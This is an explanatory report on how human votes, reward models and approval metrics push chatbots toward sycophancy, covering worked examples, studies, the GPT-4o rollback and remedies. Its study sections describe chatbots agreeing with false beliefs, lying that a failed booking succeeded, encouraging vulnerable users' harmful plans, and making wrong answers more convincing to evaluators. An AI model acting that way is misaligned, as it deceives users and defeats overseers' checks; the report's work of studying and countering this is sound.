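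The researchers behind both main studies worked for model developers. Sharma and colleagues were at Anthropic, which had collected HH-RLHF. Bhattacharjee and colleagues were at Meta, and three of them had helped create Community Alignment, the collection in which voters showed the least preference for agreement. Neither result obviously flatters the company involved, since Sharma and colleagues found a fault in Anthropic's own data, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues' result shifts some of the blame for sycophancy from voters to developers. Independent researchers should still repeat the comparison, especially with other collections that use Community Alignment's approach.

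The most serious gap is that a vote, like a thumbs-down, doesn't include the voter's prior belief. A crowdworker playing a user may even have typed an opinion they didn't hold. According to *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026), PRISM records its voters' backgrounds and self-described values, and Community Alignment includes their political stances. These details stay the same for every vote a person casts, so they don't directly record what that person thought about a particular topic. Asking a random sample of voters one extra question before they see the replies would collect that information.

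## Training a model on lay judgments

Voters in the large preference collections favour answers that agree with them only slightly, but training on their votes can make a chatbot strongly inclined to agree. A chatbot trained to score highly gives the highest-scoring kind of answer more and more often, even if it scores only a little higher than the alternative. The harm this does depends largely on whether the raters can recognise the true answer.

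### From votes to behaviour

Suppose an answer earns t points if it is true and a points if it agrees with the user:

reward = t × truth + a × agreement

Truth and agreement are each 1 or 0. Raters pick the first of two answers with probability σ(first answer's reward − second answer's reward), using the same σ as in the regressions on votes. A reward model fitted to enough of these votes will recover t and a.

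Suppose raters value truth at t = 1.0 and agreement at a = 0.6. When the person with a cold asks for an antibiotic, a reply that corrects them scores 1.0 and a reply that recommends amoxicillin scores 0.6. The correction wins 60% of the votes.

Now suppose the person is wrong about something the raters can't check, such as whether two uncommon drugs are safe together. The raters can still see which reply agrees with the person, so their preference for agreement, a, stays at 0.6, but t falls towards 0. At t = 0.2, the correction wins only 40% of the votes.

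In the last step, developers train the chatbot to score highly while penalising it for straying too far from its earlier behaviour. Under ideal conditions, this multiplies the odds that it gives the wrong answer that agrees with the user, rather than the true one, by e^(β(a − t)), where β is the optimisation strength. The next table covers a hypothetical chatbot that gives people with misconceptions only these two answers and initially gives the wrong one 20% of the time.

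| Strength of optimisation (β) | Wrong answers if raters can check (t = 1.0) | Wrong answers if they can't (t = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 14% | 27% |
| 5 | 3% | 65% |
| 10 | 0.5% | 93% |

If raters can check 90% of the misconceptions in the data, corrections win 58% of the votes overall, but strong optimisation would still raise the error rate on the 10% they can't check from 20% to 93%. A real reward model may do better. If it learns from the easy questions that true answers win, and can identify the true answer to a hard question, it will give truth more weight on hard questions than the raters did.

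In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove a general version of this result. When optimisation is weak, agreement with false beliefs increases if agreeing answers have a higher average reward than correcting ones. Agreeing answers can win most of the votes and still have a lower average reward, because a few lopsided defeats can outweigh many narrow wins. When optimisation is strong, rare answers with extremely high rewards can decide the outcome. The outcome also depends on what the model already knows. If the chatbot in the example had started with 0.1% wrong answers instead of 20%, the strongest optimisation in the table would have raised them to 5% rather than 93%.

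Shapira and colleagues tested how often publicly available reward models score agreement above correction. They took factual questions, added a user's wrong suggestion or a challenge such as "Are you sure?", and generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each prompt. The agreeing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. The researchers then had a chatbot write several replies to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score, a method called best-of-N sampling. As the number of replies grew, sycophancy increased on the prompts where agreeing replies had scored higher and decreased on the others.

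The type of question also makes a large difference. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports how often reward models that had favoured the right answer switched to a wrong one when the user suggested it. The reward model Skywork-Llama-8B did so on 12% of questions in one test and 51% of the school maths problems in another.

### Experiments with Claude 2's preference model

In 2023, Sharma and colleagues examined the preference model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2. Its training data combined human judgments of helpfulness with AI judgments of harmlessness. The researchers sampled up to 32 replies per prompt from a version of Claude 1.3 and kept the one that the preference model scored highest. They measured whether the chatbot praised an argument more when the user liked it, whether a user's suggestion changed its answers to factual questions, and whether it repeated a user's mistake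 about who had written a poem.

When the preference model chose from more replies, the chosen replies were less sycophantic about factual answers and poems. But during Claude 2's own reinforcement learning, sycophancy about poems increased, as did biased feedback on arguments. Sycophancy about poems thus moved in opposite directions with the same preference model, perhaps because the two methods started from different models and used different prompts. Some sycophancy was already present before reinforcement learning, so the preference model can't have caused all of it. But the training didn't remove that sycophancy, as it should have if the preference model strongly penalised it.

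The researchers also made a "non-sycophantic" version of the preference model by adding a request for truthful answers to the start of each conversation it scored. Best-of-N sampling with this version consistently produced less sycophantic replies. The preference model apparently held some information about truth that its ordinary scores didn't fully reflect.

Sharma and colleagues also tested the preference model on the 266 misconceptions from the experiment in which crowdworkers usually preferred the truth. It scored a persuasive endorsement of the misconception above a simple correction 95% of the time. The endorsements had an advantage in this comparison, because the corrections gave no reasons and each endorsement was the one that a similar preference model scored highest out of 4,096 attempts. When the correction included an explanation, the preference model usually preferred it, but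 for the hardest misconceptions it still preferred the endorsement 45% of the time.

The researchers then told Claude 1.3 to be sycophantic and used the preference model to choose the best of 4,096 replies. For the hardest misconceptions, about 75% of the chosen replies were still sycophantic. With a judge that always favoured the truth, the figure was about 25%, because the chatbot sometimes hadn't written a truthful reply to choose. The preference model's mistakes account for the difference of about 50 points.

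### When wrong answers become more convincing

A model trained on human judgments might also learn to make its wrong answers harder to spot. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using questions about long stories and programming problems. On the reading questions, a small language model chose between two answers and argued for its choice. The researchers trained it with a reward model based either on people's verdicts on similar arguments or on votes from Chatbot Arena. For programming, they had too few human verdicts to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests, to imitate their evaluators, who typically checked a program with two or three simple tests.

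People then judged answers from before and after training without knowing which were which. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes per question and could consult the story. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes per program. Both groups earned more for correct judgments.

| Task and training reward | Wrong answers accepted before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, people's verdicts on arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
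| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After training, the rate at which evaluators accepted wrong answers rose by 24.1 percentage points on reading questions with the first reward model and by 18.3 points on programming, while the models' accuracy barely improved. The reading model's arguments became more consistent and its invented evidence more believable. The programs became harder to read, and wrong ones could pass every test that an evaluator wrote. Evaluators judging programs spent slightly longer on the trained model's work, so they hadn't become lazier.

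These results may be largely due to how the researchers set up the training. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, inspected the code and found that the reward models never received the story. They scored only the question, the two possible answers and the argument, so they couldn't check whether an argument was true. The model in training received a shortened story, which in about 86% to 88% of cases didn't contain enough information to settle the question, so it had little chance of learning to answer correctly but could still learn to sound convincing.

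Chandna and colleagues reran the version with Chatbot Arena votes. They gave the full story to both models, switched to a newer language model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose above 70% instead of stagnating. When they shortened the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. Shortening the stories therefore explains much of the difference in accuracy, but the newer model or the new prompts must also have had an effect.

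They did not repeat the human study, so nobody knows whether the corrected model's wrong answers had become more convincing. They also did not rerun the other reading experiment or the programming one, although they found that the code had cut off about a third of the programming problems.

The original researchers reply that they built the flaws into the reward models deliberately, to imitate raters who don't have time to check a long article, and that they did not reward the model for deceiving people. They add that many developers shorten texts in training, though the leading companies may be able to afford to use full texts.

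Lay raters often judge claims they can't check, and an experiment in which the reward can't depend on the truth shows what that might lead to. This is the t = 0 case in the worked example. But the human evaluators could look at the story for three minutes, so the reward models had less information than the people they stood in for. The increases of 24.1 and 18.3 points are better taken as a warning about an extreme case than as an estimate of the effect of ordinary training.

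### Judges that aren't people

Replacing human raters with a language model doesn't remove the pressure to agree. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had an AI judge score replies against a written rubric, and trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, on the scores. They selected 20 values, such as supportiveness and empathy, because these seemed likely to make a judge favour sycophantic replies. For each value, Claude Opus wrote one rubric that emphasised it and another that emphasised its opposite. The instructions didn't mention sycophancy, but under the rubric for social harmony, the judge had to reward replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

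After 1,000 training steps, the models trained on the emphasised values agreed inappropriately in 39.88% of replies, compared with 36.93% for those trained on the opposites. The gap had grown from 0.34 percentage points after ten steps to 2.95, and was positive for all 20 values. A model trained with a neutral judge did so in 37.89% of replies, so emphasising the values raised inappropriate agreement by only about two points.

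That effect is small, given that the rubrics sometimes included explicit instructions to reward agreement, though longer training or a different model might have produced a larger one. With 20 values chosen at random, the gap was sometimes positive and sometimes negative. The experiment shows that training with a well-meant rubric can make a model more likely to agree, but not how often this happens in practice.

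An explicit instruction against sycophancy may not prevent it. In *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), Google's Gemma chose between replies by following Anthropic's Claude constitution, which discourages sycophancy. A reward model fitted to Gemma's choices still gave sycophancy a positive weight.

Yang and colleagues found that much of a model's sycophancy arises before any rater or judge compares its replies. They ran three tests on each of three models, and preference training raised the sycophancy score in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. But other language models had written many of the example answers used in the previous training stage, and those models had probably been through preference training too. Human votes may therefore have had an indirect influence that the comparison can't detect.

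### Paid annotators and users

Unlike paid annotators, who usually judge replies under instructions and have no personal stake in the question, users react to replies about their own lives when they choose to, and may have a reason to want one answer over another. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that reward models become more sycophantic when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the replies, because someone with a misconception will tend to favour the reply that agrees with it. They didn't test this conjecture, and it gets only mixed support from the votes of Chatbot Arena's visitors, who judge replies to their own questions.

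Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a chatbot on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by language models. In one task, the chatbot tried to book a ticket and the booking tool returned an error. The users couldn't see the error and tended to give a thumbs-down when the chatbot mentioned it. The chatbot learned to tell them the booking had succeeded.

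In another task, simulated users asked for support for harmful plans, such as returning to drug use. Even when only 2% of users rewarded encouragement, the chatbot learned to encourage those users and behave properly with the rest. The problem would hardly have shown up in an average over all users. The vulnerable users were fairly easy to identify because their background descriptions implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Real users are harder to assess, but they also reveal much more about themselves over time.

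Meta found more ordinary problems with users' reactions when it trained chatbots to play characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) reports that the company used trained annotators' preferences as the main reward and decided against optimising directly for predicted thumbs-ups. Users often gave no reaction to a clarifying question but a thumbs-up to the final answer, so a model that predicted their reactions favoured long answers over questions. Users also tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when chatbots say things like "have a good night", so the model learned to favour flattery. Nie and colleagues compare this with the sycophancy that led OpenAI to withdraw an update to GPT-4o in April 2025.

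*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes two chatbots that developers trained to attract "love" reactions, one moderately and one aggressively. The developers compared them with a baseline in a live product, with at least a million prompts for each. The chatbots received more love reactions when training gave those reactions more weight. But the aggressively trained one also began to end conversations unnecessarily, perhaps because, as at Meta, people often react when they say goodbye.

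Paid annotators avoid some of these problems, but they don't necessarily judge truth. Nie and colleagues asked theirs which reply was more engaging, which made sense for a product meant to entertain. They also found that a reward model's scores can be misleading when developers optimize too strongly for them. A reward model trained on user traffic scored one version of their chatbot above its predecessor in more than 70% of comparisons, but people used the product less. They now treat a predicted win rate above 65% as a warning. In the worked example, this amounts to keeping β low, which limits both the damage from a bad reward and the benefit from a good one.

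### What each remedy fixes

Expert labels help when raters can't recognise the truth. Suppose experts judging the hard questions in the worked example have a t of 1.0, lay raters have a t of 0.2, and both like agreement equally. If each group casts half the votes, the true and agreeing answers tie. For the true answer to win, experts have to cast more than half the votes on hard questions, or their votes have to count for more. A few expert labels scattered across all questions would change little. Expert labels may also reduce a, since experts are less likely to share the user's misconception.

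Few studies have directly tested whether expert labels make models less sycophantic. In the programming experiment by Wen and colleagues, evaluators who knew Python still accepted nearly half of the trained model's wrong programs, which suggests that skill isn't enough without time and good tools.

Checkable rewards replace the rater with a program, which can mark a maths answer against a key or run a full set of tests on code. When Wen and colleagues trained their models on true correctness instead, accuracy improved and the remaining wrong answers misled people much less often. This is the best evidence for any of these remedies, but it applies only to questions with a known answer.

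Rewarding correct answers to checkable questions also doesn't teach a model to disagree with people. Two of the three models that Yang and colleagues tested had a final stage of training with such rewards. During that stage, OLMo 3 became 11.7 percentage points more likely to side with users' opinions. It also abandoned correct answers under pressure slightly more often, 67.9% of the time, up from 63.8%. The other model, Tülu 3, hardly changed. A likely reason is that a typical maths problem doesn't include a user who believes a wrong answer. Developers could add wrong suggestions to checkable questions, so that a model earns the reward only by resisting them.

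Bhattacharjee and colleagues propose, but don't test, balancing the data by claim validity. This addresses a different fault, in which the reward model learns to favor agreement because agreement usually coincides with truth. Suppose raters care only about truth (t = 1.0 and a = 0), but the reward model can detect only agreement. If users are right in 80% of the conversations, the agreeing reply wins 64% of the votes, and the reward model gives agreement a weight of 0.57. If they are right in only half, the agreeing reply wins 50% of the votes and the weight falls to zero.

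Balancing doesn't help if raters really do like agreement or can't tell which reply is true. It also requires someone to determine which users were right, and a developer could use that information to correct the votes too.

Asking raters separately whether a reply is true and whether they like it would let developers choose how much each should count. *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) argues that the usual question, which response is better, inevitably mixes quality with agreement. Optimisation still makes the chatbot less sycophantic when raters value truth more than agreement, as with t = 1.0 and a = 0.6, so the paper goes too far in claiming that no amount of preference data can solve the problem.

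Separate questions should still help when raters know that a reply is true but resent it. They won't help when raters don't know whether the reply is true, and some raters may not distinguish a reply's truth from how they feel about it, just as the crowdworkers who rated news summaries barely distinguished four qualities. A developer could test this cheaply by asking one random group of raters the usual question and another group the separate questions, using replies whose truth is already established.

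Developers can also leave the votes as they are and subtract a penalty from the reward when the model agrees with a false claim. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty that stops training from making a model more sycophantic. For the hard questions in the worked example, that penalty is a − t, or 0.4. It brings the share of wrong answers back to the initial 20% but no lower, and applying it requires a reliable way to detect agreement with a false claim.

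Attempts to remove the bias towards agreement from the reward model itself have had mixed results. *One Bias After Another* removed the internal signal for agreement from a reward model made by the research institute AllenAI. The model then accepted wrong suggestions less often on a general knowledge test (36% of the time instead of 50%) but more often on school maths (89% instead of 76%). *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) reports more success, but against an artificial bias. The researchers had inserted the words "Yes, you are right." into some of the training replies, and real agreement is usually harder to detect than that.

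*From Constitutions to Control* suggests barring the reward model from giving sycophancy a positive weight. That rules out an explicit reward for it, but a sycophantic reply can still win if the grader doesn't recognise it as sycophantic.

Penalising agreement may also lead the chatbot to seek higher scores from the reward model in other ways. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) warns that correcting one bias can lead a chatbot to exploit another, and notes that reward models give higher scores to otherwise identical answers that state more confidence. It also cites an experiment by Beigi and others in which training a model to exploit a reward model's bias towards either length or agreement made it both write longer answers and agree more. Developers who penalise agreement should therefore check whether the chatbot's answers have become longer or more confident without becoming more accurate.

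## Using approval as a measure of a deployed chatbot

Companies also use people's reactions to decide whether a new version of a chatbot is ready for release and whether a released one is doing well. An approval metric is a product measure built from these reactions. Such metrics can show whether users are pleased, but not whether the answers were right. A version that more often tells people what they already think may raise every one of these metrics.

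### What each metric records

The thumbs-up rate is usually the share of ratings that are thumbs-up, so it leaves out everyone who read an answer and moved on without rating it, including people who believed a wrong one. Most people never rate an answer. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* reports that only about 0.1% of the Meta AI chatbot's messages received a "love" reaction, a similar signal.

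The thumbs-up rate depends on what people use the chatbot for. Nie and colleagues found that the ratio of positive to negative reactions differed greatly between uses such as romantic role-play and image generation. Suppose 90% of ratings are positive for role-play and 60% for images. If role-play grows from 50% to 60% of the ratings and images make up the rest, the overall rate rises from 75% to 78% without any answer improving. The ratings are most useful for finding conversations that went visibly wrong.

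People also react in words. In two public collections of chatbot conversations, *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) found that users often wrote negative feedback in later turns but rarely wrote positive feedback. A company that counts typed comments could therefore rate the same chatbot much lower than one that counts hearts.

Satisfaction surveys cover a whole conversation or product, so they can show whether people found the chatbot pleasant and useful overall, but not which answer pleased or annoyed them. They reach some people who never press a feedback button, but miss those who gave up before the survey appeared. Lower satisfaction doesn't always mean less use. Naveed and Fain's participants were less satisfied with the persona that put accuracy first, yet they had about as many exchanges with it per discussion (3.57) as with the ordinary one (3.38), although the study limited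 the length of discussions.

Return visits are less affected by politeness than ratings are, and they can show whether a product is becoming a habit, but people return for many reasons. A user may stop visiting because the chatbot solved their problem, or may return often despite repeatedly getting bad advice. Nie and colleagues report that adding image generation to Meta's character chatbots increased one measure of engagement by 1.7%, but that increase doesn't measure the quality of the chatbots' answers.

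Return visits are only loosely related to clicks. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, users whose love-reaction ratio was 10 percentage points higher on their first day had 8% higher odds of using Meta AI again in the second week. That is the difference between a 50% chance of returning and a chance of about 52%. For thumbs-up, the odds were 5% higher. These are correlations, and people who like a product may both click more and return more.

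A company can compare two versions of a chatbot on any of these metrics with an A/B test. The company assigns users to the versions at random, so a difference too large to be chance must come from the version. In the test of Meta's chatbot trained to attract love reactions, the most aggressively trained version received 28% more of them, or about 280 extra per million prompts. Its average score from a reward model trained on annotators' judgments of helpfulness was 16% lower. The test established that the training caused the extra reactions, but it didn't measure whether they were worth having.

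Short tests also miss slow effects, because users often need more than a week to discover that advice was wrong. Nie and colleagues ran seven-day tests, and seven of the eight versions they released increased engagement.

### An A/B test that chooses the worse model

Suppose 70% of users already believe the correct answer to their question and 30% believe a wrong one. Users approve of 80% of answers that agree with their belief and 50% of answers that contradict it. Model A is always correct, and Model B always agrees with the user.

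| Users | Approve of A | A correct | Approve of B | B correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right belief (70%) | 80% | 100% | 80% | 100% |
| Wrong belief (30%) | 50% | 100% | 80% | 0% |
| Everyone | 71% | 100% | 80% | 70% |

Approval rises by 9 points while accuracy falls by 30. A larger test wouldn't help. It would make the company more confident in the wrong choice, and the margin of error with 10,000 users per model is already only about 1.2 points.

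The 9 points are the share of users who are wrong (30%) multiplied by the penalty for contradicting them (30 points). If the penalty were only 10 points, Model B's approval would still be 3 points higher, and accuracy would fall just as far. A more realistic update might side with a tenth of the mistaken users and correct the rest, which would raise approval by 0.9 points and lower accuracy by 3. A product team could easily take the rise in approval for a small improvement.

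Differences in who clicks can distort the result further. Suppose 1% of the people who approve press thumbs-up and 3% of those who don't press thumbs-down. Thumbs-up then make up 45% of the clicks for Model A and 57% for Model B. Both figures are far from the true approval rates, and the gap between the models has grown from 9 points to 12.

The example assumes that people always reward more agreement, but Conlon and Schwardmann's participants didn't want a chatbot more sycophantic than usual. Even when users have no such wish, approval can mislead a company if its new model corrects people less often than its current one.

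### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI rolled out a sycophantic update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 24 and 25 April 2025, after a favourable A/B test. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward in training. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback probably amplified the shift toward sycophancy.

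Before the release, OpenAI's automated evaluations generally looked good. OpenAI also ran an A/B test with a small number of users, looking at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between two replies and patterns of use, and these users seemed to like the model. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They didn't specifically report sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, although the company's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, discourages it. OpenAI chose to rely on the users' reactions over the testers' impressions, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

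OpenAI watched early use and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday something was clearly wrong. That night the company changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published the same week, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That change should help when people tire of flattery, but it would do little for someone who never discovers that an answer was wrong and so remains satisfied.

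The second account, from 2 May, focused more on how OpenAI decides to release a model. The company said it would add sycophancy tests to that process and give more weight to hands-on testing. It would treat problems such as hallucination, deception and unreliability as reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests look good. It also planned an optional early testing phase for some releases and fuller announcements of changes.

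Both accounts come from the company itself. Neither gives numbers for the A/B results, such as how much approval rose, or shows whether factual accuracy fell. The case is good evidence that an A/B test can miss serious sycophancy, but it doesn't show how often this happens.

### Ratings from real conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma and colleagues analysed more than 500,000 Claude conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. An automated classifier flagged those with "disempowerment potential", meaning that the chatbot might lead someone to false beliefs, make moral judgments for them, or take over decisions that should reflect their own values. All three kinds received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than the average conversation.

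The classifier also flagged signs that the harm had actually happened. When users appeared to have adopted false beliefs, their ratings were again above average. When they had acted against their own values or adopted the chatbot's moral judgments, ratings were well below average, and those conversations often contained expressions of regret. Users seem to give lower ratings for harm they notice, but they have trouble noticing that their own beliefs are false.

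This evidence is observational. People who seek personal support may simply rate more generously, although the pattern was similar across subjects. Each rating covered a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same person would have rated a more careful reply. Severe cases were rare. Even the most common kind occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations in the study's sample of ordinary traffic.

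Sharma and colleagues found that flagged conversations became more common in the ratings data over the year, but they caution that the people giving ratings may have changed. For example, as models make fewer basic mistakes, fewer people click to complain, so other kinds of conversation make up more of the data. The same problem affects any thumbs-up rate tracked over a long period.

There is less evidence about factual accuracy. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* reports, based on a reading of messages that received love reactions, that they included many warm farewells as well as factual answers that users apparently thought were correct. But the reward model trained on these reactions was poor at telling factual answers from non-factual ones, so the paper describes it as useful mainly for tone and style. This doesn't prove that the users couldn't tell the difference, because the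 reward model was small and may have lacked the necessary factual knowledge.

Praise can also reward the wrong behaviour. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* found that prompts leading to positive feedback were slightly more toxic than random ones, possibly because some users were thanking the chatbot for doing something it should have refused to do.

### Public leaderboards and the effect of style

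People who vote on public leaderboards don't represent users as a whole. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) reports that 88.6% of its leaderboard's voters had a college degree and that their median age was 31. According to *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* by LMArena (now Arena), about 70% of votes on Arena are the first of a session, so Arena votes mostly record early impressions. A leaderboard can show which replies its voters prefer on the prompts they type.

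Part of that preference is for presentation. On Scale AI's leaderboard, replies 2,000 tokens (word fragments) shorter than their rival won only 20% of the time, while those 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. In 2024, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, introduced a way to adjust for this, called style control:

probability that A beats B = σ(strength of A − strength of B + g × style difference)

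The regression estimates both g and each model's strength from the votes. For length, the style difference is the difference in length between the two replies divided by their combined length, so 20 extra tokens matter much more in a 40-token reply than in a 520-token one. Headings, lists and bold text have their own terms. Length had by far the largest effect. After the adjustment, two small models, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini, fell below most of the leading models of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose.

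Scale AI published rankings with each adjustment made separately. Models can share a rank when the votes don't clearly separate them.

| Model | No adjustment | Length | Formatting | Loading time | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| GPT-5 Chat | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5 | 10 | 3 | 3 | 8 |
| o3 | 9 | 10 | 5 | 11 | 9 |

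Voters tended to prefer replies that took longer to load. Scale AI suggests that people may take a longer wait as a sign of deeper thought.

In 2025, Arena extended the method to emojis and emotional tone. Very positive replies had beaten neutral ones 64% of the time. With the adjustment, the more restrained Claude 3.7 rose in the rankings, while Grok-3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick fell. Meta had tuned that version to appeal to voters. Arena said Meta should have made clear that it was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025), and then tightened its policies.

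Even with style control, votes are not a test of whether a reply is true. Longer replies may win partly because they explain more, in which case the adjustment removes some real quality. And if two replies have the same length, layout and tone but only one agrees with the voter, the adjustment doesn't correct for the effect of that agreement on the vote.

Developers can also gain by choosing which results to publish. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) criticised undisclosed private testing on Arena and selective reporting of scores. If a developer tests ten equally good versions, and chance typically moves each score by 5 points, the highest-scoring one will appear about 8 points better than it is. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputes some of the paper's facts, including the share of open models on the leaderboard, which it puts at 40.9% rather than 8.8%.

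Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records several changes since then. If Arena tested a model anonymously, it now marks the model's score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive after release, which should reduce the advantage of a lucky result. It removes votes from people whose voting looks arbitrary. In August 2025 it went back to unadjusted scores as the default for chatbots that search the web, because style affected those votes differently. Since May 2026 it has also adjusted some votes to offset a preference for the reply on the left.

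Arena has also begun to rank models that carry out tasks, using what happens during the work, such as whether users download the resulting files or have to try again. These signals can also mislead. One score originally measured whether a model fixed a mistake after the user corrected it, so a model that got things right the first time earned no credit. Arena changed the formula in September 2026.

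### Why companies still need approval

Users know better than experts whether they understood an answer, whether its tone grated and whether it helped with what they were trying to do. An accurate model is also not enough by itself. Bean and colleagues found that chatbots' scores on medical tests did not predict how well people did with the chatbots' help.

A company that ignores its users and checks only factual accuracy could miss real faults. Nie and colleagues found from live traffic that their chatbots often answered in English when people wrote in Hindi. After they collected examples and retrained the model, the failure rate on a difficult test set fell from 75% to 1.5%. A drop in engagement helped them notice that one version used too many emojis. They also reduced needless refusals in user traffic from over 20% to under 5%.

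Some of what users say may be hard to get any other way. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) had a language model improve its answers using either the user's written feedback or only the conversation, and concluded that the feedback contains information the model can't detect on its own. Even in the GPT-4o case, user feedback was among the signals OpenAI was watching when it recognised its mistake. OpenAI notes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, so it is a good reason to read the conversation.

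### A workable set of measures

A company can keep its approval metrics and add four measures that show what they leave out.

The first is an expert audit of a random sample of all answers, whether or not users rated them. At least two experts should grade each answer without seeing the user's rating or which version produced it. If 10% of answers are wrong, a sample of 400 answers is enough to estimate that share to within about 3 percentage points. Detecting a rise from 10% to 13% between versions takes roughly 1,800 answers from each, or fewer if both versions answer the same questions. The experts have to read real conversations, so the company needs users' permission, and users who give it may differ from those who don't.

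The company should also report approval separately for correct and incorrect answers. A random sample contains too few rated answers for this, so experts need to check extra samples of answers that got a thumbs-up and answers that got a thumbs-down. Suppose a month brings 80,000 thumbs-up and 20,000 thumbs-down, and experts find that 88% of the thumbs-up and 76% of the thumbs-down went to correct answers. Then 82% of the 85,600 correct answers got a thumbs-up, as did 67% of the 14,400 incorrect ones. The gap of about 16 points measures how well the ratings separate correct answers from incorrect ones among people who click.

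That split can still favour the wrong model. In the invented A/B test, users approve of 80% of Model B's correct answers and 71% of Model A's, because Model B's correct answers go only to people who already agree with them. Users also approve of 80% of Model B's incorrect answers, which is the warning sign.

Seeded questions, which the company writes around common misconceptions, show the difference directly. Testers ask the chatbot each question neutrally, then with the wrong belief stated, then with the user objecting to the correct answer. Model A would correct every misconception, and Model B would correct none. The set should also include true beliefs, so that a model can't pass by contradicting everyone, and work of known quality. When a user said they liked a piece of work, Naveed and Fain's ordinary chatbot gave it warmer feedback in 94.7% of the comparisons that showed a difference,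 compared with 65.2% for the persona that put accuracy first. To learn how people react to being corrected, the company can recruit participants, record their beliefs, and then have them rate the answers.

Later outcomes take the longest to collect. The company can ask a random sample of users after a week or a month whether they acted on an answer, whether it held up and whether they would change their rating. Where records exist, such as whether a customer's refund arrived, they are better than memory. Users who still believe a wrong answer will report that all went well, so experts should also check some of the answers that users say went well.

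A company should decide before the test how it will use these measures. A sensible rule is to reject any new version that does worse on the audit or the seeded questions, then choose among the remaining versions by approval. Model B would fail on both the audit and the seeded questions, whatever its thumbs-up rate.
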